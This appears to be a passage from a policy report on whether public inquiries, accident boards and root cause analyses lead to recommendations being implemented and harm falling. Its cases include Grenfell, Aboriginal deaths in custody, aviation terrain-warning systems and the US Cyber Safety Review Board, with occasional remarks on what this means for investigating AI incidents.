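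The 9/11 Commission's evidence was weakest on the plot itself. Much of its account came from prisoners in CIA custody, whom the CIA did not let the commissioners question. They had to rely on the agency's written reports of its interrogations, and they disclosed this in their report. In 2007 it emerged that the CIA had recorded some interrogations on video, had not told the commission, and had destroyed the recordings in 2005. An investigator who accepts an AI company's summary of an incident without seeing the transcripts would run much the same risk.

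## What public inquiries and royal commissions changed

Until recently, hardly anyone tried to find out what became of the recommendations made by British public inquiries. This should be easier than it is for national security commissions, which work mainly from secret files, because most British public inquiries examine less secret matters, such as fires and hospital deaths, and publish much of their evidence online.

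### How an inquiry runs

Under the *Inquiries Act 2005*, the minister writes an inquiry's terms of reference, which set its scope. The minister must consult the chair first, but doesn't need the chair's agreement and doesn't have to consult victims or the public. The National Audit Office examined five inquiries in detail for its *Investigation into government-funded inquiries* (2018) and found that only the Baha Mousa inquiry, into the death of an Iraqi civilian in British Army custody, had consulted widely on its terms.

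A House of Lords committee proposed in 2024 that ministers should need the chair's consent to change an inquiry's terms of reference once it is under way. The government refused, and the Cabinet Office's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) argued that ministers should keep the final say in case circumstances change.

Departments also lend staff to the inquiries they sponsor, as they did in seven of the ten inquiries in the National Audit Office's sample. The department's officials typically made up between a fifth and a third of the team. These officials know the subject and where to find the files, but the inquiry may be investigating their own department, and bereaved families who distrust the department are unlikely to be reassured by their involvement.

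The chair then collects documents and questions witnesses, and can compel people to give evidence if necessary. Inquiries in the sample heard an average of 200 witnesses over 102 days and considered more than 52,000 documents. The auditors also sampled ten investigations by parliamentary select committees, and none heard more than 31 witnesses or sat for more than six days.

Under the Inquiry Rules 2006, a report may not include explicit or significant criticism of anyone unless the chair has sent that person a warning letter, setting out the criticism and the evidence for it, and allowed a reasonable time to reply. This is fair to people whose careers may be at stake, and it catches errors. It also takes time, which is probably one reason why inquiries spend longer on the report (45% of their duration) than on hearings (40%).

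The 26 inquiries that the auditors counted between 2005 and 2018 lasted 40 months on average and cost at least £239 million in total, or about £9 million each. Lawyers were the largest expense. Inquiries have since become slower and more expensive. According to the Cabinet Office, statutory inquiries that finished in the five years to early 2025 took nearly five years on average, and live inquiries cost more than £130 million in 2023/24. The inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire cost £173 million, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley.

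Once the chair has delivered the report and told the minister that the work is finished, nobody can use the inquiry's powers to demand evidence of how the government responded.

### Who checks afterwards

Parliament's select committees could check whether the government acts on inquiries' recommendations, but they rarely have. In 2017 the Institute for Government's *Government must act on public inquiry recommendations* reported that committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries held since 1990, which together had cost £639 million.

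The best follow-up of the six, which required no new powers, came after the inquiry into poor care and high death rates at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire. The health department published an interim plan within a month and a two-volume plan nine months later, and the Commons health committee held its own investigation. Ministers met weekly to go through the report, and the inquiry's chair stayed in touch with them.

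The National Audit Office counted 620 recommendations from eight inquiries. The government had accepted 45% of them and explicitly rejected 7%. It had accepted another 33% "in principle", in part, or subject to wider reform. It had given no clear answer to the remaining 15%, nearly all of which came from the Leveson Inquiry into the press. Counting the qualified acceptances raises the acceptance rate to 78%.

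It was even harder to find out whether recommendations had been implemented. The auditors could readily find information about progress on each recommendation for only four of the eight inquiries. In 2014 the government promised to respond to inquiries within six months, but it gave a detailed response in that time to only two of the next eight to finish.

A House of Lords committee proposed 33 improvements to the way inquiries work, and the government accepted 19 of them. Ten years later, a second Lords committee found that the government had implemented none of the 19, according to Kingsley Napley. By 2025 the government could list two as done. One was keeping the contact details of people who had worked on past inquiries, and the other was collecting the procedures those inquiries had used.

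The second committee said it was "inexcusable" not to implement recommendations, particularly accepted ones, according to UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* (2024). The committee wanted a permanent joint committee of both Houses to question ministers, publish the status of every accepted recommendation, and look for recurring proposals. The government marked six of the nine main recommendations as accepted, but left the most important, the joint committee, for Parliament to decide. In September 2026 a Commons committee was still considering how Parliament could do this monitoring, and expected to finish early in 2027.

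After bushfires killed 173 people in the Australian state of Victoria in 2009, the state government appointed a former police chief, Neil Comrie, to monitor what it did about the royal commission's recommendations. Comrie later gave evidence to the Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee. Such a monitor continues working after the commission ends but covers only that commission's recommendations, so a government must be willing to appoint a new one after each disaster.

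### Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower

In July 2009 a fire in Lakanal House, a 14-storey block of flats in south London, killed six people. It spread quickly, partly because panels on the outside walls burned through within minutes. In March 2013, after the inquests, the coroner wrote to the government and the London Fire Brigade with recommendations. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, in west London, spread to the building's new cladding and killed 72 people.

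| Coroner's recommendation, 2013 | Grenfell, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Revise the official guidance on fire safety in buildings, including how fire spreads over outside walls | The government had promised a review but had not published new guidance |
| Encourage landlords to consider adding sprinklers to existing high-rise blocks | Landlords remained free to decide, and the tower's flats had none |
| Clarify when residents should stay in their flats and when they should leave | The fire brigade advised residents to stay for nearly two hours |
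| Train fire commanders to expect fires that spread beyond one flat | Commanders had no training in recognising the need for an evacuation |

The government accepted the coroner's recommendations but did not implement them, according to *Government to explore potential for ‘wider reform’ of inquiries system* (Markson, 2025). Witnesses told the Lords committee that the Grenfell fire might never have happened if the government had implemented them.

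That may be too strong for the cladding. The Grenfell inquiry found that the tower's outside walls already broke the building regulations, and that manufacturers had misled customers about how their products behaved in fire tests. Clearer guidance would have made choosing the wrong cladding harder to defend, but it would not have stopped manufacturers from misleading customers. The claim is stronger when applied to the advice that residents stay put. The inquiry concluded that commanders should have ordered an evacuation about an hour earlier than they did, and that this would probably have saved lives.

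The inquiry published its first report, about the night of the fire, in October 2019. Most of its 46 recommendations were for fire services and the owners of tall buildings. For example, the report recommended that owners be required to tell the fire service what their buildings' outside walls were made of, and to prepare individual evacuation plans for residents who could not easily get out alone. In 2022 ministers refused to require these plans, partly because of the cost. A later government introduced a version of them that took effect in April 2026.

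The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's second report, published in September 2024, covered the causes that had built up over decades and contained 58 recommendations. The inquiry recommended a single regulator for the construction industry, because responsibility had been spread among many bodies. It also called for a national college for firefighters, mandatory accreditation for fire risk assessors, and recognition of fire engineering as a profession. The government accepted 49 recommendations in full and nine in principle, according to Edwin Coe's *The Government’s Annual Report 2026 on its response to the Grenfell Tower*.

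The government now publishes regular updates on these 58 recommendations and three left over from the first report. According to the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026), it had completed 12 of the 61 by February 2026, 21 by May and 30 by September. It expects to finish by the end of 2029, twelve years after the fire. The fire services have completed 9 of their 13 recommendations, and 9 of the 28 on construction are complete. Some of the other construction recommendations need new laws.

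A recommendation marked "complete" may have led to less than a reader would assume. The government closed two recommendations on emergency planning in the summer of 2026, explaining that ministers had decided how to intervene when a local body is failing and had told local responders about a programme to refresh their guidance.

The tally also omits whether unsafe cladding has been fixed, which is probably what people who live in tall buildings care about most. At the end of July 2026 the government was monitoring 4,697 residential buildings over 11 metres tall with unsafe cladding. Builders had finished work on 1,833 of them, or 39%. But the government thinks it has found only 64% to 81% of the buildings its programmes will eventually cover, so the finished share of all those buildings is between a quarter and a third.

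Some of the reforms since the fire did not come from the inquiry. The government banned combustible cladding on new high-rise homes in 2018, before the inquiry's first report, and its main building safety law, passed in 2022, followed a separate review.

To prevent a repeat of what happened after Lakanal House, the inquiry also recommended that the government be legally required to keep a public record of recommendations from inquiries, coroners and select committees, with its reasons for rejecting any of them. The government accepted this only in principle and promised a record of inquiry recommendations. Deborah Coles, director of INQUEST, a charity that supports bereaved families, told MPs this was "a real betrayal", according to Inside Housing's *MPs hear why the government needs to prioritise a national oversight mechanism*. Critics at the same hearing complained that departments would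 report on their own progress, and that the record would leave out inquests and anything from before 2024, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2025). Either limit would have excluded the Lakanal House recommendations, which came from inquests held before 2024.

### Candour by law

Witnesses from the companies that had refurbished Grenfell Tower were reluctant to give evidence to the inquiry because they feared prosecution. In 2020 the Attorney General promised that prosecutors would not use a witness's oral evidence against that witness. The promise resembled the protection of evidence in aviation investigations, but the government improvised it after the hearings had begun, and it angered many of the bereaved.

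Parliament has been working on the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which would place a legal duty on officials to be candid with inquiries and investigations, and make it an offence for them to mislead the public. It is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the football stadium in Sheffield where a crush in 1989 killed 97 Liverpool fans. The police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans.

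The House of Commons passed the Hillsborough Law bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, after months of argument about whether it should apply to spies. *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* (Lawless, 2026) reports that it will apply to them, with a secure procedure for sensitive information, because bereaved families insisted. The duty would also cover some private bodies that carry out public functions (Full Fact, 2026). The bill then went to the House of Lords, which scheduled its second reading for 1 September.

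The two methods suit different witnesses. Someone who had made an honest mistake might respond to the threat of another criminal offence only by calling a lawyer. A promise like the Attorney General's would have done little at Hillsborough, where senior officers wanted to protect the force and themselves. An investigator who may meet both kinds of witness has reason to want both methods.

### 339 recommendations on deaths in custody

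Australia's Royal Commission into Aboriginal Deaths in Custody began work in 1987 and investigated 99 deaths. Its final report, in 1991, contained 339 recommendations with 547 separate parts, according to *Review of the implementation of the Royal Commission into Aboriginal Deaths*, a page from NIAA, the federal agency for Indigenous affairs. The commission found that Indigenous people in custody did not die at a higher rate than other prisoners, and that so many died because the police and courts locked up so many of them. Some of its recommendations therefore aimed to keep people out of custody, while others called for safer cells and better medical care.

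In 2017 the federal government hired Deloitte Access Economics to find out how many of the royal commission's recommendations governments had implemented. The *Review of the implementation of the recommendations of the Royal Commission*, published the following year, concluded that governments had fully or mostly implemented 78% of them, partly implemented 16%, and not implemented 6%. Garlett, in *Thirty-three years on, Aboriginal people are still dying in custody*, divides the 78% into 64% fully and 14% mostly implemented, but still writes that governments have implemented very few of the recommendations.

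The accounts differ because the two sides mean different things by implementation. Deloitte mostly assessed the actions governments had taken, and relied heavily on information from those governments. Jordan, Anthony and colleagues objected in *Joint response to the Deloitte Review of the implementation of the recommendations* (2018) that this scope and method could misrepresent how much had changed. According to Godwin's *The dangers of misinformation surrounding Aboriginal deaths in custody* (2021), thirty-three academics and professionals endorsed their statement, which called the review "misleadingly positive".

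A prison service can adopt a rule that staff must check on at-risk prisoners and be marked as compliant, even if staff don't check on a particular night. Anthony, Jordan and colleagues (2021), in *30 years on*, searched coroners' reports on later deaths for failures to follow the recommendations, and found that some of these failures had been fatal. Coroners' reports are good evidence because coroners hear sworn testimony about what staff did. But the reports cover only deaths, so they can't show how often staff followed the rules and a prisoner survived.

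Governments took decades to carry out some recommendations. In 1991, Australia's Royal Commission into Aboriginal Deaths in Custody recommended that governments abolish the offence of public drunkenness, because it brought so many Aboriginal people into police cells. Victoria still had the offence in 2017, when police arrested Tanya Day, a Yorta Yorta woman who had fallen asleep on a train. She hit her head in a cell and later died. The state abolished the offence in 2023, after her family campaigned for it.

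Other recommendations are almost impossible to score. The commission recommended that governments make imprisonment a last resort. New South Wales and Victoria both have sentencing laws that say this, so an assessor who looks at legislation could reasonably mark the recommendation as implemented. Yet Indigenous people made up about 14% of Australia's prisoners in 1991 and about 30% in 2021, although they are less than 4% of the population.

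The record of deaths since the report is also mixed. More than 470 Indigenous people died in custody in the following 30 years. But the death rate among Indigenous prisoners has fallen since the 1990s, and for most of this century it has been lower than the rate among other prisoners. Safer prisons probably account for some of that fall. Deaths continued because many more Indigenous people were imprisoned, the problem the commission had considered most important.

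The critics' interpretation of the 78% is therefore more convincing, although the figure may be a fair estimate of how much governments did on paper. The government would have learned more from a review that picked out the few recommendations that could have prevented most of the deaths, then visited some cells to check whether they had been carried out.

### What inquiries achieve without changing policy

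Inquiries can be worth having even if no policy changes. The Iraq Inquiry took seven years, considered 150,000 documents on Britain's part in the war, and made no formal recommendations. But it gave the families of dead soldiers an account of the decision to invade that the government had not written. In their reply to the Lords committee, ministers similarly credited inquiries with exposing past injustices and letting victims finally be heard.

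A reliable account can also have practical consequences. In 2012 an independent panel published its findings from official documents on Hillsborough. The High Court then quashed the original inquest verdicts of accidental death, and in 2016 a new jury found that the fans had been unlawfully killed. Inquiries sometimes lead to compensation too. During the inquiry into the contaminated blood products that infected tens of thousands of NHS patients with HIV or hepatitis C, the chair recommended interim compensation, and the government began paying it before the final report.

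The Nuffield Foundation's paper takes this argument furthest. It treats inquiries as part of a public right to justice, and proposes a standing institution to investigate systemic harm for the benefit of victims and the wider public. On this view, judging an inquiry only by its recommendations misses its main purpose.

The weakness of this defence is that many victims want the recommendations carried out. Coles told the Lords committee that families are affected psychologically when they see an inquiry's results "left on a shelf" and have to keep pressing the issue themselves. Bill Wright, co-chair of Haemophilia Scotland, described the inquiry process itself as "highly traumatic" and its aftermath as often highly frustrating.

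A good account does not always require a full statutory inquiry. The Hillsborough panel worked mainly from documents, without public hearings or the power to compel witnesses, and reported in less than three years. It depended on public bodies agreeing to hand over their files, which they had not done for two decades. The infected blood inquiry had full legal powers but took almost six years, and many of the patients who had campaigned for it died before it reported.

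## Whether adopted recommendations reduced harm

A government can carry out every recommendation in a report without making anyone safer. To find out whether harm fell, somebody has to compare the number of accidents before and after the change and rule out other reasons for the difference. Commercial aviation is the best place to try this because officials have counted its accidents for decades.

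### Aviation's long improvement

Flying has become much safer, and Richards and colleagues note that people attribute much of this progress to shared databases of investigated accidents. American Airlines had about 25 accidents per million departures in the late 1950s and about 4 in the early 1980s, according to figures reproduced in *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002). Worldwide, airlines averaged one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, according to their trade association, IATA (2026).

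Investigations are only part of the reason flying became safer. Analysts cited by FlightGlobal also credit more reliable engines, better cockpit displays and training that teaches crews to work together. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* stresses the new technology in each generation of aircraft, though Airbus has a commercial interest in that explanation. Airlines would have wanted reliable engines even if nobody had ever investigated a crash. But some of the other improvements came partly from investigations, so it isn't possible to measure the effect of investigations by subtracting everything else.

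Fatal airline accidents are also now too rare for yearly totals to show the effect of any single recommendation. There were seven in 2024 and eight in 2025.

### Do organisations learn from accidents?

Haunschild and Sullivan looked for a finer measure. They studied 310 US airlines and the 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents that these airlines had between 1983 and 1997. Using the NTSB's reports, they sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error, and calculated how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years. Their measure of variety was

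H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with a single cause scores 0. An accident with two mechanical faults and a pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

Airlines whose past accidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents and incidents, after allowing for the airline's size, age, profits and number of past events. The average was about 4 events per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within single events was associated with about 0.9 fewer events per 100,000 departures, and the same increase in variety across an airline's events was associated with about 1.7 fewer.

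The authors think that varied accidents make it harder to blame the pilot and stop there. An executive told them about an airline where one pilot took off without de-icing the plane and, within a year, mechanics forgot to put covers back on two engines. The accidents looked unrelated until the airline noticed that people had been hurrying to leave on time in both cases.

The effect did not appear at the 12 largest airlines, which had about 40% of the events. The paper suggests that these airlines learned more from the whole industry's experience.

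This study is good evidence that airlines learn from accidents, but not that they learn from investigations. Every event in the sample had an NTSB record, so there was no uninvestigated group for comparison. Thorough investigators may also list more causes, so the variety of causes may partly reflect the quality of the investigation. That would be encouraging for accident boards, but the data can't confirm it.

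Madsen (2009) asked a simpler question about American coal mines in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*: does a fatal accident make another one less likely? The sample covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents from 1983 to 2006. A summary from BYU, Madsen's university, gives the main results:

- After a fatal accident, the risk of another at the same mine fell by about 85% for two years. It was back to normal after about five.
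- At other mines in the country, the risk fell by 2.5% to 3%.
- A minor accident lowered the risk of a fatal one at the same mine by 7% for a year.

If the estimates are right, the 2.5% reduction at other mines saves far more lives than the 85% reduction at the mine where people died. The average mine has a fatal accident only once every 250 years, so cutting its risk by 85% for two years prevents less than a hundredth of an accident. The country had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5% reduction prevents about one a year. The 85% estimate may also rest on very few events. At the average rate, only seven or eight of the 938 accidents would have been followed by another at the same mine within two years, even if nobody had learned anything. Large mines, which employ more people, would raise that number somewhat.

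Madsen could not tell from the data why the risk fell. Madsen suspects that a death reminds miners to follow the procedures they already have, and that the effect fades as people leave, since 37% of the workforce turns over each year. Inspectors and new regulations may also have contributed. A mine's two years of greater care could therefore come from fear rather than from anything the investigators found.

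Madsen and Vinit Desai then compared learning from failure with learning from success in *Failing to Learn* (2010), using the record of orbital rocket launches. They found that organisations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and forgot those lessons more slowly. The size of the failure and the organisation's earlier experience also affected how much it learned. But unlike a successful launch, a failed one normally brings an investigation, a pause and a redesign, so the comparison can't separate the value of investigating from the value of being forced to stop.

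Lessons also do not always last. The Space Review describes a Delta rocket lost in 1986 because of a wiring fault. Teams then inspected the wiring of other boosters, ran tests and developed new tools to prevent damage, but twelve years later the same simple type of fault destroyed another rocket.

Madsen prefers that organizations learn from less harmful events, and Morgan, in *Learning From Failed Attempts*, reports the advice to learn from smaller mistakes. This is hard to do. In the coal mines, people learned very little from a minor accident and forgot it within a year.

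### A warning before the mountain

The clearest example of a recommendation that reduced harm concerns airliners that flew into mountains. In these crashes, the aircraft works normally and the crew does not know the ground is close. Such crashes killed more than 9,000 people between the time airlines began flying jets and the mid-1990s, according to the FAA and Flight Safety Foundation's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain Education and Training Aid*.

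A ground-proximity warning system measures the aircraft's height above the surface directly below and calculates how fast the ground is approaching. If it detects danger, it plays a spoken warning to pull up. Scandinavian Airlines proposed the idea in the early 1970s, and the engineer Don Bateman developed it at an American equipment maker.

The FAA required it on large airliners in December 1974. The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000) attributes this decision to studies of earlier crashes and NTSB recommendations. At the start of 1974, the agency still maintained that existing instruments were safe enough if crews were disciplined. The TWA crash in Virginia that also led to confidential reporting happened on 1 December. The FAA published its rule 17 days later, almost a year before the NTSB finished its report on that crash. Earlier investigations had already shown why the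 device was needed, but the Virginia crash made requiring it urgent, much as the Chatsworth crash later did for positive train control.

| Aircraft | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Large US airliners, which had to have the system by the end of 1975 | About 8 terrain crashes a year | One every 2 to 5 years |
| US regional airliners, most of which did not need it until the 1990s | Not given | About 3 aircraft lost a year |
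| Scheduled airliners worldwide | 1.5 terrain crashes per million departures in the 1960s | 0.15 per million by 2015 |

The first two rows come from the training aid, which gives two figures for the later American rate, one crash every two years and one every five years. Even the higher rate is a fall of more than 90%. The worldwide figures are from Flight Safety Australia's *Don Bateman* (2023).

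The warning system accounts for only part of the fall in crashes. The training aid also credits wider radar coverage, better approach lighting, instrument landing systems and a separate alarm that warns air traffic controllers when an aircraft is too low. The regional airlines are a useful comparison because they flew in the same country over the same years without the device. But they flew smaller aircraft, and without a figure for the years before 1975, nobody can tell whether their crashes also became less frequent.

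In the mid-1990s, fewer than 5% of commercial jets worldwide lacked the system, but they had nearly half of the terrain crashes. Their rate of terrain crashes per aircraft was nearly 20 times that of jets with the system. Some of the gap must be due to older aircraft and poorer airports, but these probably don't explain all of it.

Near misses provide more direct evidence, because investigators can consider what would have happened without the alarm. *An Investigation of Reports of Controlled Flight Toward Terrain (CFTT)* (Porter and Loomis, 1981) is based on 258 relevant reports found among about 23,000 sent confidentially to NASA. In 18 serious incidents, the cockpit terrain warning or the controllers' alarm first prompted the recovery. In six of these, it was apparently the only warning, and the aircraft would most probably have crashed without it. Reporting was voluntary, so the true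 number of crashes avoided may be higher.

The first version was unreliable. It sounded a pull-up warning about once every 750 flights, and 83% of pilots in an early survey worried about false or unnecessary alarms. Manufacturers improved it until short-haul crews heard the warning about once every 5,000 flights. A study of American accidents, *The performance of warning systems in avoiding controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) accidents* (1982), found no evidence that false alarms had caused a crash.

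Taken together, this is strong evidence that the device saved many lives, although nobody can say exactly what share of the fall it caused.

#### Fixing the fix

The FAA at first exempted many small propeller airliners from the requirement because experts thought they could climb away from danger more easily than jets. NTSB investigations showed that these planes crashed into terrain too, and in 1992 the FAA extended the requirement to those with ten or more passenger seats.

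The system also detected only the ground directly below the aircraft, so it gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, got its warning too late and hit a ridge, killing 159 people. The NTSB recommended that the FAA test a newer version, which compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain, and require it if it worked. Two government studies of crashes between 1985 and 1995 concluded that the new version could have prevented 95% to 100% of them. The FAA issued a rule in 2000 and gave operators until March 2005 to comply.

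A year after that deadline, Potter (2006), an FAA official, wrote in *SE001* that no US-registered aeroplane with the new system had flown into terrain. But *Has EGPWS (TAWS) helped lower the flying risk for commercial transport aircraft* (Bateman, 2015) lists four crashes of aircraft that had it, including an American cargo plane at Birmingham, Alabama, in 2013. Bateman thought the crews in three of these crashes would have survived if they had obeyed the warnings. One pilot ignored them for 38 seconds and switched the system off, believing that the map was wrong.

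Bateman worked for the manufacturer, but these failures are a useful caution against overstating the recommendation's success. The recommendation worked because engineers built a good device, regulators made airlines install it, and most pilots followed its instructions.

### Root cause analysis in hospitals

Hospitals have had much less success with root cause analysis, a method borrowed from industry in which a small team reconstructs an incident, looks for the underlying causes and proposes remedies. Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has required an analysis after the most serious unexpected harm to patients. Health services in many other countries use the method too.

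Hospitals have used root cause analysis for more than two decades, but there is still little evidence that it protects patients. *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety* (Martin-Delgado et al., 2020) reviewed 21 studies and found only two that could to some extent link the method to safer care. Many of the studies examined the quality of reports or interviewed staff instead of measuring harm, so the lack of evidence does not mean that the method failed.

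One likely problem is that the teams often recommend weak solutions. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) examined 302 analyses from eight years at one American academic hospital. Only 106 proposed solutions, 731 in total. Training was the most common, at 20%, and another 15% told staff to follow existing policy. The same kinds of event kept happening despite repeated analyses.

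Safety specialists rank remedies by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The version best known in hospitals comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and the table simplifies it.

| Strength | Examples | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Remove the hazard, or redesign equipment so that the mistake is impossible | If the new design is faulty or somebody bypasses it |
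| Intermediate | Checklists, software alerts, extra staff | If people are too busy to use them, or ignore them |
| Weak | Training, reminders, warning labels, new written policies | If people forget, or leave |

Concentrated potassium chloride, for example, can stop a patient's heart if a nurse mistakes it for a harmless salt solution. A hospital can tell nurses to read labels more carefully, but a tired nurse may still misread one. It can instead remove the concentrate from the ward so that nurses there can't pick it up by mistake.

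Hibbert and colleagues (2018) used this ranking in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* to grade 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses in the Australian state of Victoria. They rated 8% strong, 44% medium and 48% weak, and 72% of the analyses contained no strong recommendation.

The ranking makes sense, but it only predicts how well an action will work. The ground-proximity warning would count only as intermediate because it leaves the pilot to act, yet it was one of the most successful safety devices in aviation. Positive train control would rank as stronger because it applies the brakes itself. A device can also depend on training, since a pilot has to know how to respond to the alarm. Investigators who recommended only strong actions would sometimes miss a cheap, weaker one that works well enough.

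Hospital teams often pick weak actions because they have only a few weeks, a small budget and authority over one hospital. They can rewrite a ward's policy within days, but they can't make a drug company change its packaging.

A health service that pools its findings can do better. After studying reports of suicides on its psychiatric wards, the Department of Veterans Affairs introduced a checklist in 2007 to help staff find and remove physical hazards, especially fixtures that patients could use to hang themselves. Watts and colleagues (2012) found that the suicide rate on these wards fell from 2.64 to 0.87 per 100,000 admissions. The study had no comparison group, and suicides on wards are rare, so chance or better care may explain part of the fall. Still, safer cells probably had a similar effect for prisoners in Australia, and removing a fixture protects patients without relying on staff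 to remember the danger.

### When investigation seems to work

These cases suggest four conditions under which investigations reduce harm. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | Best evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar systems | Airlines with uniform fleets learned more from varied accidents than airlines with many types of aircraft | Demonstrated as a pattern among US airlines, inferred for other industries |
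| Frequent events that teach something new | Accident rates fell after varied accidents, but seldom after repeats of the same kind | Demonstrated as a pattern for all but the largest airlines |
| Somebody able to act on the recommendation | Terrain crashes fell where regulators required the warning system | Inferred from a few cases |
| Physical or procedural fixes that last | The improvement at coal mines disappeared within about five years, while warning systems stayed in cockpits | The fading is demonstrated, the reason for it inferred |

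The first condition matters because one investigation can then protect thousands of people who were nowhere near the accident, as the coal mine figures suggest. AI should meet this condition well, since copies of a model are more alike than any two aircraft. NASA was at the other extreme, with a handful of shuttles and few flights, but its small fleet was not the main reason it failed twice.

FlightGlobal's *North America and western Europe's accidents fall* quotes Bateman as saying that the risk of terrain crashes had not changed since 1975 in many parts of Asia, South America and Africa. He partly attributed the better record in North America and western Europe to rules there that made the newer warning system compulsory. Rich countries also had better radar and airports, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules.

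None of the statistical studies compares investigated accidents with similar uninvestigated ones. No government would leave a fatal crash unexamined for the sake of an experiment, but a board that receives more near-miss reports than it can handle already has to leave some without a full investigation. If it chose among similar minor cases by lottery, it could later check whether the operators it investigated went on to have fewer accidents than the others.

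## Why some investigation bodies are weakened or closed

In January 2025 the US government dismissed every member of a board that was investigating a Chinese hack of American telephone companies. The same administration has also tried to close a board that investigates chemical accidents, but Congress has kept it open. The two boards had very different legal protection, which largely explains why only one is still working.

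### What independence consists of

An accident board is independent if the people it may criticise can't stop it from investigating or publishing its findings. Its independence depends on at least five arrangements, and a board can have some without the others.

| Arrangement | A body that had it | A body that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Chemical Safety Board: only Congress can abolish it, because a statute created it | Cyber Safety Review Board: a president can abolish it, because an executive order created it |
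| Appointment and removal | NTSB: members serve five-year terms, and the law lists the grounds for removing them | Cyber Safety Review Board: one memo ended every membership |
| Budget | NTSB: Congress sees the board's request at the same time as the White House | Cyber Safety Review Board: a cybersecurity agency that it might have to criticise paid for it |
| Choice of cases | NTSB: the law tells it to investigate civil aviation accidents, so no official has to approve each one | British public inquiries: a minister decides whether to hold one and what it covers |
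| Publication | Chemical Safety Board: no other agency may review its reports | Cyber Safety Review Board: its reports went to a cabinet secretary and the president before the public saw them |

The NTSB began inside the Department of Transportation, so it was often investigating a sister agency, the FAA. Congress made it a separate agency several years later (DFRLab, *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024).

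Complete independence would be a bad idea, because a board that chose its own members and set its own budget would be accountable to no one. The practical aim is to make government interference slow and public, so that the government has to defend it.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

OODA Loop's *Is it Time for an “AI NTSB”?* traces calls for an NTSB for computing back to 1991. In May 2021, after Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds and used it to break into federal agencies, President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). It started work in February 2022.

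The board's members served part-time and kept their regular jobs. About half came from government bodies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and the rest from companies such as Google and Verizon. This let the board recruit people with current expertise who might never have joined full time, but it also meant that members could end up judging their own employer or a competitor. Heather Adkins of Google, for example, stepped aside from a case about Microsoft's cloud services.

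The board could not subpoena anyone. In 2023 the department asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it subpoena power, but Congress did not act.

#### The case it never took

Biden ordered the board to begin with SolarWinds, but it never reviewed that case. Rob Silvers, the department official who chaired the board, said the White House and the department had decided together that a newer problem, Log4j, was a better use of its time. Outsiders suspected that the review was dropped because it might embarrass the government over its own security, or because the board might not be able to get the evidence without a subpoena. Nobody has proved either suspicion, but a board that could choose its own cases and compel evidence would not have attracted them.

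The SolarWinds hackers abused Microsoft's systems for checking users' identities, and DFRLab points out that the same kind of technology was at the centre of the Microsoft case in 2023. An earlier review might have drawn attention to the technology's weaknesses, though Microsoft would still have had to fix them.

#### Log4j and Lapsus$

In late 2021, a severe flaw came to light in Log4j, free software that a vast number of programs use to keep logs. The board reported in July 2022 that it had found no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw before it became public. Security commentators praised the report, but its recommendations were broad and it came out while the problem was still unfolding. Four months later, the government disclosed that hackers backed by Iran had used the flaw to get into a federal agency.

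The second report, in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a criminal group that broke into large companies with simple tricks. Critics asked why the board had chosen a group that the industry had already studied closely. The report still led to the clearest case of a regulator acting on the board's advice. One of the tricks was SIM swapping, in which a criminal persuades a phone company to transfer a victim's number to another phone. The Federal Communications Commission adopted rules against it in November 2023, and its chairwoman said the commission was doing what the board had recommended.

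#### The Microsoft report

In May and June 2023 a group linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. The group had obtained a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to confirm users' identities. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but did not. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a second flaw meant it also gave access to government accounts. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

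The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had written its own alert, which relied on a log of who was opening which mailbox. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers who paid for a premium service, so most victims could not have spotted the intrusion this way.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board based this partly on a comparison with other cloud companies, which had security controls that Microsoft lacked.

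Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft but still did not know how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it published a blog post giving a likely cause. It admitted to the board in November that the post was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March 2024, after the board repeatedly asked when it would. If only Microsoft had reviewed the theft, the post would probably have stayed uncorrected for longer.

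The board thanked Microsoft for its full cooperation and managed this case without a subpoena. But Microsoft had good reason to cooperate because it sells a great deal of software to the government. A company with less government business to lose could have refused.

#### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, according to GeekWire. Sixteen of the 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft, and the company said it was acting on all 16. It also added 18 security objectives of its own. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told all staff to put security first whenever it conflicted with another priority.

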